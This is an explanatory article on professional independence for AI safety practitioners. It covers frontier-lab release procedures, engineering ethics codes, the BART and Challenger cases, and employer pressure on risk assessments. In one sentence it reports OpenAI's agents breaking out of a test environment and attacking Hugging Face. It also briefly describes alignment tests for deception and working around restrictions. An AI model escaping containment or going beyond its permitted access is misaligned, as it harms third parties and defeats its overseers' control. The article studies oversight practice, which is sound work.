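# Professional Independence for AI Safety Practitioners

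## AI safety practitioners and what professional independence means

AI safety practitioners find, measure, report or reduce the risks of AI systems. Some work for outside evaluators, but many work for the developer, so the company that pays their salary also owns the product they judge. Professional independence is the ability to reach a professional judgement, state it and act on it without the employer controlling its content or punishing the practitioner for it.

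AI safety is a young occupation without clear boundaries. *An AI ethics ‘David and Goliath’* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022), a study of conflicts between technology companies and their staff, defines an "AI practitioner" as anyone who develops, deploys, uses or assesses AI inside an organisation. Safety practitioners are a smaller group whose work routinely produces bad news.

### The work and its documents

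Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out what harmful behaviour a hostile user could draw from it. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a well-defended network. An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it deceives its users or works around a restriction. OpenAI described a mix of internal testing, red-teaming and outside collaboration in its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

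Safety practitioners keep working on a model after its release. OpenAI (2025) described teams that monitor how people use its models, act against abuse and pass what they learn back to the safety teams upstream, in an update on its voluntary commitments. Practitioners also investigate incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company then paused much of its model development for two weeks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, includes incident investigation in its guidelines for a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence about how risky a system is. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

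Much of this ends up in documents such as system cards and risk reports. A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the tests it ran and the results. A risk report is broader. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models together and states whether Anthropic thinks their benefits justify their risks.

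A developer's safety framework, its published policy for managing catastrophic risk, sets out what must happen in response to test results. Twelve companies published one after an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in 2024, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Many frameworks rely on thresholds, which describe in advance the capabilities that call for extra precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and the safeguards must also cover its development. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands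 of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but legislators have started to base reporting duties on them. OpenAI published a separate governance framework in 2026 to connect its practices with California's frontier AI statute and the EU's code of practice. A practitioner's view on whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore matter to regulators as well as product teams.

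### From a finding to a release decision

Suppose a red-teamer at OpenAI finds that an unreleased model gives a novice real help with a biological threat. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets out what should happen next. (The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported, so the details may change.)

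Other people's decisions affect a red-teamer's findings before testing begins. The framework applies to a deployment only if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an earlier safeguards report does not already address. When this is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, decides whether the framework applies. If the group rules a model out of scope, the red-teamer may never get to run the test.

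A short schedule can also limit what testers find. The Decoder noted in 2025 that, according to press reports, OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. The company's head of preparedness answered that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Both may be true, since automated tests are fast and easy to repeat. But OpenAI itself treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a surprising result like the red-teamer's probably comes more from slow manual probing than from automated tests.

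Next, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report, together with any observations that affect how to read them. This is the first point at which someone can edit the finding. The framework does not require the original tester to see or approve the final text. An editor can drop a caveat or replace a strong word with a weaker one even if nobody has decided to suppress anything.

The advisory group then reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research, which means delay. The members judge all the evidence, including how sound the test method was, so they can discount the red-teamer's result for good reasons. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms.

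If the group accepts the finding, it then considers whether the safeguards are enough. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers how the harm could come about, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group aims to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protections, provided that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk and that OpenAI announces it. OpenAI can therefore limit its response to a finding even after the group accepts it.

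The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The Board can reverse a decision. ETV Bharat reported at the time that, under the framework's first version, every report went to leadership and the Board together. In version 2, a Board committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, so on paper a director may now have to ask for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November blog post, is vaguer still, saying that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This wording could reflect loose drafting or a real change.

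OpenAI may redact or summarise what it releases, for example to protect intellectual property or safety, so the public version of the finding can be less detailed than the one the chief executive saw.

Anthropic's procedure has fewer stages. Its experts draft the risk report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. However, they must approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes this exception. The internal criticism goes to the chief executive with the report, and later to the Board and the Trust, which helps a dissenting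 expert a good deal because the objection stays on the record even if it is overruled. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted text and can compare it with the public version.

An unwelcome finding can pass through a company's internal process and be made public. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first time the company had placed a model at that level. An OpenAI vice president told reporters that the safeguards this triggered might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, according to Business Standard. The case is good evidence that the process works for some findings, but it doesn't show how many are dropped earlier, because those leave no public trace.

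### Candour, refusal and security

Professional independence has three parts. Candour is telling decision-makers what one believes about a risk, including uncertainty and unwelcome findings. Refusal is declining all or part of a task while trying to keep the job. Security against retaliation means the employer does not harm practitioners for reporting a risk or refusing a task. Dismissal is the obvious harm, but *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, also lists punitive transfers, reduced duties, withheld promotions and threats.

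A person can have any one of these without the other two. For example, an evaluator has candour if her blunt memo reaches the chief executive word for word. But she lacks the other two if her manager then orders her to run a test she considers unethical and drops her from the next project because of the memo.

An engineer at another company may have no independence beyond the ability to refuse work. Company policy lets him opt out of working on a military product, but it bars him from giving his reasons to anyone who makes decisions about the product, and opting out hurts his next pay review.

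In the third case, which is easy to overlook, a tester has a contract that makes her almost impossible to dismiss or demote. However, she must carry out every assignment, and her manager rewrites her reports before decision-makers see them. Nobody retaliates against her, but they never learn her actual view.

American law makes job security the hardest part of professional independence to achieve. Employment in almost every US state is at will by default, which means either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute, a contract or a court-made exception forbids that particular reason. A practitioner can therefore resign at any time, which has some value, but resigning removes a critic from the organization. An employer does not have to show that a dismissal was fair. A practitioner who loses a job after an unwelcome report usually has to show that the report was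 the reason and that the law protects such reports, and both can be difficult.

### Neighbouring ideas

Whistleblowing means taking a concern outside the normal line of reporting, such as to a regulator or a special internal channel. Ganz and Koch describe whistleblower protections as a way for insiders to raise risks that their company has not addressed. Professional independence applies earlier, when a red-teamer files a routine report to a manager. Lawyers call such a report duty speech, and the law does not protect it consistently. A company where professional independence worked well would probably need fewer whistleblowers, though it would still need some.

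Academic freedom includes choosing one's own research questions and publishing the answers. A safety practitioner can be independent without either, as long as their findings reach the people who make the decisions. The dispute over Timnit Gebru's departure from Google illustrates the difference. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team and left after a quarrel about a paper on the risks of large language models. According to Ryan and colleagues, Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove her name because it said the paper did not meet the company's bar for publication. Gebru called that a smokescreen for stifling criticism. Ryan and colleagues say she was fired, while Google maintains that she resigned and that it accepted her resignation. If Google's account is right, the quarrel was about publication standards, which many employers control, but if Gebru's is right, the company was controlling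 the content of a professional judgement, which is a matter of professional independence whether or not the work counts as academic.

Independence also differs from neutrality. A practitioner may think the whole industry is reckless, or may badly want the product to succeed. Either view can bias her work, and colleagues are right to check for that. But the remedy is to scrutinize the evidence. An employer who let only people without opinions assess risk would have few qualified candidates.

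Independence also does not include a veto. OpenAI's advisory group has none, and a lone red-teamer can hardly claim more. The decision-maker has to weigh a risk against benefits and against other risks that the red-teamer has not studied, and is accountable for the result. A practitioner who is overruled after a fair hearing therefore keeps her independence. A hearing is fair if the decision-maker receives the finding as the practitioner stated it, receives it before deciding, and gives a reason that addresses it. If the advisory group reads the biological finding, judges the test method too weak and explains why, the red-teamer may be frustrated, and may even be right, but her independence is intact. If a manager instead cuts the finding from the Capabilities Report and the group never sees it, her independence has been harmed, even if the model ships on the same day in both cases.

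The distinction is weaker in practice than it looks, because a company can stage hearings that never change anything. Losing many arguments in a row does not prove that the hearings are staged, since the evidence may have been weak each time. Written reasons for each decision help employees judge which is the case. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information.

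### The employer as client and judge

A house buyer who hires a surveyor wants to hear about a rotten beam, because the buyer will live under the roof. At a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, the client for a safety assessment is more like the seller. The developer commissions the assessment, decides its scope and timetable, owns the results and stands to earn money from a release. It also decides whether a finding should hold up the product and whether the person who made the finding deserves a promotion. This arrangement can go wrong without anyone being dishonest, because a practitioner who knows who will read the report and what that reader hopes to see has a reason to soften it before anyone asks.

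The developer does have reasons to want the truth about its model's safety, since a disastrous release would drive away customers and invite lawsuits. Its staff also understand the model better than any outsider. OpenAI says that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which suggests that it does not always put a quick release first. But the developer collects most of the revenue from an early release, while the harms that the frameworks describe, with deaths in the thousands, would fall largely on people outside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 on a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development above safety.

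The employer can also decide whether the assessors exist as a team at all. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says these staff report to its head of safety. This may be a sensible way to organise specialists, and nobody appears to have lost a job over it. Still, the company could reorganise the team that assessed its models on its own authority. Bringing in outsiders only partly reduces that control. OpenAI has a programme of embedded evaluators, who work with access to its staff and systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*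 (2026) reported that one of the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved.

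## The argument for a duty to the public, and the objections

The argument that safety practitioners owe something to the public, as well as to the company that pays them, has four premises.

1. Outsiders cannot check the practitioner's judgement, at least before a release, because they lack access to the model and the test results.
2. The employer has a stake in the answer.
3. If the answer is wrong, the harm may fall on people who have no contract with the employer and never agreed to the risk.
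4. Few people will keep giving honest answers if honesty costs them their jobs.

Anyone who accepts all four should conclude that the practitioner owes the public an honest judgement, that the employer may not pay the practitioner to change or withhold it, and that the practitioner needs protection to give it.

For most jobs, at least one of these premises is false, which is why most employees have no such duty. A restaurant owner has a stake in what the cook says about the soup, but customers can taste it. An accountant who warns a studio that its next film will flop may know things that outsiders don't, and the studio may not want to hear them, but the loss falls on investors who chose the risk.

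The argument rests on the interests of people outside the contract. An employer can pay an engineer to give up her weekends or the rights to her code, because those are hers to sell. The safety of strangers belongs to neither of them, so their contract cannot settle it. Much other work also affects strangers, but safety assessment differs because strangers rely on it where they cannot check it, and a developer that publishes a system card invites them to rely on it.

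Workers in AI companies already argue along these lines. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, examined 25 collective actions over AI in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020. The workers claimed a say on three grounds: that the system governed their lives, that they should control what they make, or that they knew the system closely. A red-teamer's claim rests mostly on close knowledge, which is a good reason for decision-makers to hear her but a weak reason to let her decide.

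The premises easily support a minimal duty for the practitioner to report honestly to the people in charge. A duty to take her concerns beyond them needs more support, because doing so breaks a confidence and she may be mistaken. Engineers and computing professionals have reached different answers about how far their own members' duty extends.

### What the codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) 2018 code obliges computing professionals to speak up when they notice that a system could cause harm. If the people in charge fail to reduce the danger, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". Capricious or misguided reports can also do harm, according to the code, so professionals should assess the situation carefully before reporting. They should also fully disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties".

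The ACM's members have a special responsibility to give "objective, credible evaluations" of risk to employers, clients, users and the public. According to the article *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals*, they should also take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* quotes a stricter clause that, read literally, covers every frontier model. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it.

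Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) promise to put the public's safety, health and welfare first, and to reveal without delay anything that "might endanger the public or the environment". The IEEE's code does not specify who should receive the disclosure, or what a member should do if a manager hears the warning and overrules it.

The National Society of Professional Engineers, or NSPE, has the most exact rules, in a code it last revised in July 2019:

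- **Risk evaluation.** Engineers must be objective and truthful in professional reports and include all relevant information. They must tell an employer when they believe a project will not succeed.
- **Being overruled.** If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate".
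- **Refusing to sign.** Engineers may not complete, sign or seal plans that break applicable engineering standards. If the employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.
- **Confidentiality.** Engineers may not reveal an employer's information without consent, except where the law or the code itself authorises or requires it.

The exception in the confidentiality rule is important because otherwise an engineer who notified an authority would break the same code. But the exception applies only within the code, and a court enforcing a confidentiality agreement doesn't have to respect it.

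Suppose the red-teamer's finding about biological weapons reaches OpenAI's advisory group, and the group sets it aside. Under the ACM code, she would have to consider whether whistleblowing had become necessary. Under the IEEE code, she would have to disclose the danger, but she would have to choose whom to tell. If the NSPE code applied to her and the decision endangered life, she would have to notify an outside authority. But the "endanger life" condition is easier to apply to a cracked beam than to a model that might help one user in a million, and she would have to judge for herself whether it was met.

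### What stands behind the codes

The ACM and the IEEE can discipline only their own members. ACM members agree to abide by the code, according to Communications of the ACM. Under an older edition of the IEEE's policies, a hearing board can find against a member by a two-thirds vote and recommend censure (a letter), suspension or expulsion. Nobody needs to belong to either society to work in computing, so an expelled member loses little beyond the membership.

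The NSPE is also a voluntary society, but engineers in the United States must obey state registration laws, and the state boards have their own conduct rules. A board can take away the licence an engineer needs to sign certain plans. A licensed engineer can therefore tell an impatient manager that signing would end her career, and that any other licensed engineer the manager asks will have the same worry. The duty can also extend to the manager. In one case the NSPE set out for ethical review, a supervisor who was himself a professional engineer overruled a colleague and then fired him for insubordination, and the reviewers had to consider whether the firing was ethical.

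AI safety has no licence, no disciplinary body and no agreed standard of practice. If a tester refuses to endorse a weak assessment, the developer can give the job to somebody else, who risks no professional penalty by accepting. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan compare internal AI ethicists with lawyers, who work on a company's behalf but within the legal code. A company that hires its own ethicist, by contrast, keeps control over how far anyone may apply that expertise to the company itself.

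The lack of a standard also makes it harder for a safety practitioner to defend a refusal to sign. The NSPE's rule on refusing to sign relies on "applicable engineering standards" that both sides can look up. A safety practitioner can usually point only to the employer's own framework, which the employer can rewrite. If the company later says it fired her for poor work, no neutral body can judge whether her work was poor. Incompetent testers and compliant ones also benefit, because no board will strike them off.

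### The BART engineers

The best-known test of what a professional society can do for a dismissed member is the case of Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), which was building a fast commuter rail system around San Francisco. Westinghouse had a $26 million contract for the automatic train control. Most of what follows comes from Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. Unger was a partisan, since he led the IEEE committee that pressed the society to step in. He worked from documents and did not interview the people involved. BART refused to explain the dismissals to anybody.

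Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, had spent ten months with the Westinghouse group. From April 1969 he wrote five memos criticising the project, and in one report he predicted that failures in the finished system would stop a train every three and a half hours. His managers made no significant response. Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, raised similar problems and was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, objected to how BART and its contractors supervised installation and testing, and to opening dates he thought obviously unrealistic.

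In November 1971 the three took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, one of BART's directors. Helix circulated a report and went to the press. At a public meeting in February 1972 a consulting engineer presented the criticisms and the contractors defended their work. The board backed management ten votes to two, or eight to two by another account. Management then identified Helix's sources. In early March it told them to resign or be fired, and when they refused, it fired them without written reasons. According to the abstract of Friedlander's *The Case of the Three Engineers vs. BART*, Hjortsvang said the general manager accused them of disloyalty.

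On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a train ran through the end of Fremont station and injured several people. Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* explains that a short circuit in a transistor had corrupted a speed command, so the train accelerated when it should have slowed. A legislative report and a panel of engineers working for the state senate broadly confirmed the three men's concerns.

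Bruder had telephoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers before the board meeting. The society's local chapter studied the complaints, found them essentially sound and reported to the state senate in June 1972, which led to the legislative investigation. The society did a good deal for passengers but very little for the engineers. It took some steps towards a lawsuit on their behalf but never followed through. Some of its own officers charged the local chapter with unethical conduct, citing a rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board threw out the charge and commended the chapter. By the end of the year the society had dropped out. Unger writes that it apparently did so under pressure from members who worked for the firms running the project.

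The IEEE acted later and more cautiously. Its committee published the story in September 1973, and in January 1975 the society filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the engineers' lawsuit. The IEEE took no position on the facts, but asked the court to hold that an engineer's contract contains an implied term to protect public safety, so that firing an engineer for keeping to it would breach the contract. Soon afterwards BART offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000. The engineers had sued for $885,000. They accepted because they were short of money and unsure of winning, and because they had weakened their case by falsely telling management that they were not behind Helix's intervention. The court therefore never ruled on the IEEE's argument, though lawyers used it in later cases about professional codes and dismissal.

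The timing suggests that the brief helped, but nobody can tell by how much. It arrived almost three years after the dismissals. According to Unger, the men's careers took between one and two years to recover, so it came too late to prevent most of the damage. In 1978 the IEEE gave them an award and $750 each.

The same year, the IEEE set up a procedure to support members who suffered for following its code. The first case was Virginia Edgerton's, who lost her job after raising a problem with New York City's police dispatch system, according to the Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *IEEE’s Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*. According to *Nine Ways to Restore Ethics Advice and Support to Strengthen IEEE’s Tagline*, a critic's piece in IEEE Spectrum, the society closed its ethics hotline in the mid-1990s, removed from two committees the members who had pushed for such help, and never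 published its reasons. This is one side's account of a dispute, and a later edition of the IEEE's policies still lists a section called "Ethical Support" in its contents. However, IEEE's *What to Know Before Submitting a Report*, the instructions for its reporting line as of April 2026, excludes matters involving members' employers. It also excludes "potential, hypothetical, or future issues", which covers nearly everything a safety practitioner worries about.

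### Whether insiders see what others miss

Writers who hold that outsiders cannot check the judgement often cite a statistic. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover only 16.5%. They take these figures from a 2018 law review article by Katyal on accountability in AI, which is not a fraud survey. The original source is probably the *Report to the Nations*, a recurring study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, but Ganz and Koch do not name it. The figures are at least eight years old.

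They also show less than the guide claims. Figures of this kind cover only detected frauds, and nobody knows how the undetected ones would divide. A count of frauds uncovered through tips would not show that legal protection produced the tips, since people also report without it. A company has far more employees than auditors, so employees might catch more fraud even if each one was much less likely than an auditor to notice any.

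The fraud numbers are also hard to apply to AI. Fraud has usually happened already, and an investigator can confirm it from the accounts, whereas a warning that a model could help someone build a weapon is a forecast that may stay in dispute for years. The comparison may even weaken the case for protecting safety practitioners in particular, because their job is to look for problems, which makes them more like the internal auditors than the tipsters. If the same pattern held in AI companies, engineers and support staff outside the safety team would find a large share of the important problems, and they would need protection at least as much.

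The evidence from AI workplaces is thin too. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found no case in their archive in which management had identified a harm. But they collected protests by workers and excluded anything management started, so the archive was unlikely to contain many such cases.

BART is better evidence. Hjortsvang learned of the problems by working inside the contractor's team and described them in writing more than three years before the crash. Once somebody told outside engineers where to look, they confirmed the problems within months. This suggests a weaker premise than the usual one: outsiders seldom know there is anything to check until an insider raises it, but they can often check it then. This premise still supports a duty to report, but it gives less support to treating the insider's judgement as final.

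### Objections and replies

**Experts disagree too much.** Specialists disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is, so an appeal to "professional ethics" may be a personal opinion presented as a professional standard. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan partly concede this, writing that the AI ethics community widely agrees that reducing harm is good but agrees less on how to determine what counts as a harm or what to do about it. Practitioners' own habits also give the objection some force. In a 2020 study by Orr and Davis, reviewed by Ryan and colleagues, many of the 21 AI practitioners interviewed put legality before ethics and could not describe their own organisations' ethics codes.

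The objection is strong against a practitioner who claims professional authority for the view that a company should stop building frontier models, but much weaker against the duty to report. Two testers who disagree completely about the chance of catastrophe can still agree that a model gave working instructions in six of twenty attempts, and that a report that omits this is misleading. Disagreement is also a reason to want candid reports, since a chief executive who hears only one view will not know there is a dispute. Refusal is harder to defend this way because it usually depends on a view about what the risk justifies.

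**Managers answer for the whole firm.** Managers weigh more than the one risk a practitioner studies, and they take the blame if the company fails. The NSPE code also requires engineers to act as "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers. These are good reasons to let managers decide, which the duty to report allows, but not to let them control what the practitioner tells them or punish her for it. BART's directors heard both sides in public before they voted, so the engineers' concerns arguably had a fair hearing, even though later studies largely vindicated the engineers. The firings came afterwards and did not help the board weigh the evidence.

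Managers have a better point about disclosure outside the firm. A practitioner who goes to a regulator because she lost an argument takes part of the decision away from the people who answer for it. The codes address this by setting conditions for disclosure, such as danger to life or leaders' failure to act. Those conditions are vague, but they exclude ordinary disagreements about product quality.

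**Practitioners have biases and interests too.** A safety team that never finds anything may lose its budget. A practitioner may want to be the person who stopped a disaster. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan observe that internal ethicists face pressure to prove their value to the employer, which could push them towards alarm as easily as towards silence. Distortion by the employer is a separate and larger subject.

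The codes address this mainly by requiring disclosure. Under the NSPE code, engineers must reveal any conflict of interest that could appear to influence their judgement, and may not falsely or maliciously damage another engineer's reputation. Ganz and Koch would protect a report whatever its motive, provided that a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe it. That seems right for deciding whether to punish someone, because a resentful engineer can be correct about a defect. But the motive is relevant when decision-makers judge how far to believe the report. The BART engineers were broadly right about the trains but untruthful about their own part in the affair, and both facts affected how their case ended.

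**A licence could entrench insiders.** Much of the engineers' protection comes from licensing, so an obvious proposal is to license safety practitioners too. The older IEEE policies give the standard argument for licensing engineers, which is that a licence shows they meet minimum levels of education, experience and competence, and so helps to protect the public. The same document commits the society to "aggressively" representing its members' interests in the licensing process, which is what critics of licensing fear.

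Critics can point to two cases in which the engineering profession wrote its own convenience into its ethics. The NSPE's code used to ban competitive bidding, and the society defended the ban as a protection for public safety. A federal court ordered it to withdraw the rule as an unlawful interference with engineers' right to give clients price information, and the Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978. In California, the charge against the BART engineers' defenders also rested on an ethics rule that shielded engineers from criticism by other engineers.

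The danger would probably be greater in AI safety at present. Somebody would have to set an examination while test methods are still changing, and the people with the most experience of frontier models work for the developers. An early licence could make those companies' methods the standard and shut out academics and volunteers who find faults that the companies miss. It would also do little good unless a law required a licensed person's signature before a release, because engineers' bargaining power comes from their employers' need for that signature.

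A voluntary society could do some of the work sooner. It could publish a standard for reporting test results, give confidential advice, and tell a court whether a dismissed tester's work was competent. The California society did something close to this within months, but backed down when members who worked for the contractors objected. Many members of an AI safety society would work for a handful of developers, so it would need money and officers from elsewhere before a dismissed tester could count on it.

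## How employer pressure changes a risk assessment

BART's managers didn't alter Hjortsvang's memos, but they did little about them and later fired him. An employer can also change the assessment itself, often before the assessor has found anything. Undue pressure is influence on a judgement through reward, threat, deadline or scope rather than evidence. It can be hard to recognise because most of it looks like the ordinary management decisions that any assessment needs, such as what to test, when to stop and how long the report should be.

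### Choosing the question and the threshold

An employer can get a reassuring answer about a model's risk without interfering in the testing, by choosing which question the testers answer. For example, a model may not provide a complete recipe for a pathogen but may still help a novice past the step where most novices fail. Testing only for the complete recipe would then give a reassuring result, even though helping the novice is closer to OpenAI's definition of a High biological risk.

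Testers fine-tune a model, or train it further on specialised data, to learn what a determined misuser could get out of it. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of an April 2025 Financial Times investigation, reports that the company had run them only on older and weaker models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods. Even if that is all true, a reader of the report couldn't tell what a fine-tuned o3-mini would do.

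The limit matters just as much. If a model gives workable instructions in six of twenty attempts, it is rated dangerous under a limit of five and acceptable under a limit of ten. A company that sets the limit before the test cannot fit it to the result. Sometimes there is a good reason to change it afterwards, for example if the test proved too easy, so anyone checking the assessment needs to know when and why the limit changed.

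### Cutting time and access

Many dangerous behaviours are rare, and a short test will usually miss them. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 500 attempts on average and a tester can make 100 attempts a day. Her chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ, which is 18% after one day, 63% after five days and 98% after twenty. If her manager stops her after one day, she will probably report, truthfully, that she found nothing.

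OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in spring 2024 is an early example with accounts from both sides. Three people told the Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began. The tests took a week, and the Safety Advisory Group had limited time to analyse the results. A representative of the preparedness team said a week was enough, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and promised more time in future.

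In OpenAI's favour, the preparedness representative had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders in April: if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result would then have meant launching without some improvements rather than not launching at all, so the testers had less reason to dread one. Staff also expected the model to pass, and none of the Post's sources named a danger that the tests had missed. The episode is good evidence that a deadline shortened a safety test, but not that the test gave the wrong result.

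The Financial Times investigation a year later suggests that the pressure on testing time continued. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with a newer model, o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, attributes the account to eight people familiar with the matter. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one tester called the shorter schedule "reckless" and thought the company should be growing more cautious. Eight sources make the shorter schedule credible, but their accounts are less useful for judging how much less thorough the testing became, because the company also moved to automated tests.

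Restricting access has a similar effect. A tester who can use only the finished product can't easily tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has it and refuses to use it, so she learns little about what would happen if someone got around the refusals. She may also receive an earlier version than the one released. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of models still in development, and that a former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models, but only someone with access to both could confirm that.

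### Reversing the burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on what has to be proved. The team waits if the rule is to show that the system is safe, but goes ahead if the rule is to show that it is dangerous. A manager can switch from one rule to the other without disputing any facts. The switch matters more after a short test, which leaves more doubt.

The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA on a conference call that cold would make the rings slower to seal. They advised against launching with the rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit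 (about 12 °C), the lowest ring temperature on any previous shuttle flight.

NASA officials challenged the reasoning, and the data were mixed because seals had been damaged on a warm flight as well as on the coldest one. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer in private. A senior executive then told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers went on to recommend a launch over their engineers' objections.

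Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that he and his colleagues had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when a flight review normally required engineers to show that a launch was safe. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know of the engineers' original advice.

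The engineers probably could not have met that burden in one evening, although they had better evidence than they used. The discussion focused on flights with damaged seals. A plot of all the flights would have shown that the four with the coldest joints all had damage, compared with only a few of the roughly twenty warmer ones.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had flown with damaged seals so often that they had come to accept the damage as normal. She rejected the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, and argued that NASA officials routinely questioned contractors hard. If she is right, the burden of proof had been shifting for years, because each flight that survived a damaged seal made the next objection harder to sustain. The same could happen at an AI developer. After five releases without a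 catastrophe, managers may start asking the assessor to explain why the sixth would be different.

### Editing, rewards and silence

An editor can change what a report conveys while keeping every sentence true. For example, a tester might write, "The model gave workable instructions in six of twenty attempts, and we ran out of time before trying the strongest attacks." The final version might read, "The model gave workable instructions in a minority of attempts." The edit removes both the number and the warning that it is probably too low. Comparing the drafts would reveal these omissions, whatever the editor's motive.

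Public evidence of such editing at AI companies is thin. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in late 2026 and wrote that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he put more weight on culture than on particular rules or laws. His job put him in a good position to see how seriously the company took those reports, but a general complaint about culture doesn't establish that anyone altered a report.

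An assessor can have more to lose from raising a false alarm than from clearing a dangerous model. If she holds up a launch over a false alarm, her colleagues know within days and know whom to blame, whereas the harm from a dangerous model may come a year later or never, and dozens of people will share the responsibility. A bonus for shipping on time, or equity that gains value from a successful launch, adds to this imbalance. Boeing's delegated engineers, who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries, were in a similar position. The Post reported that William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date.

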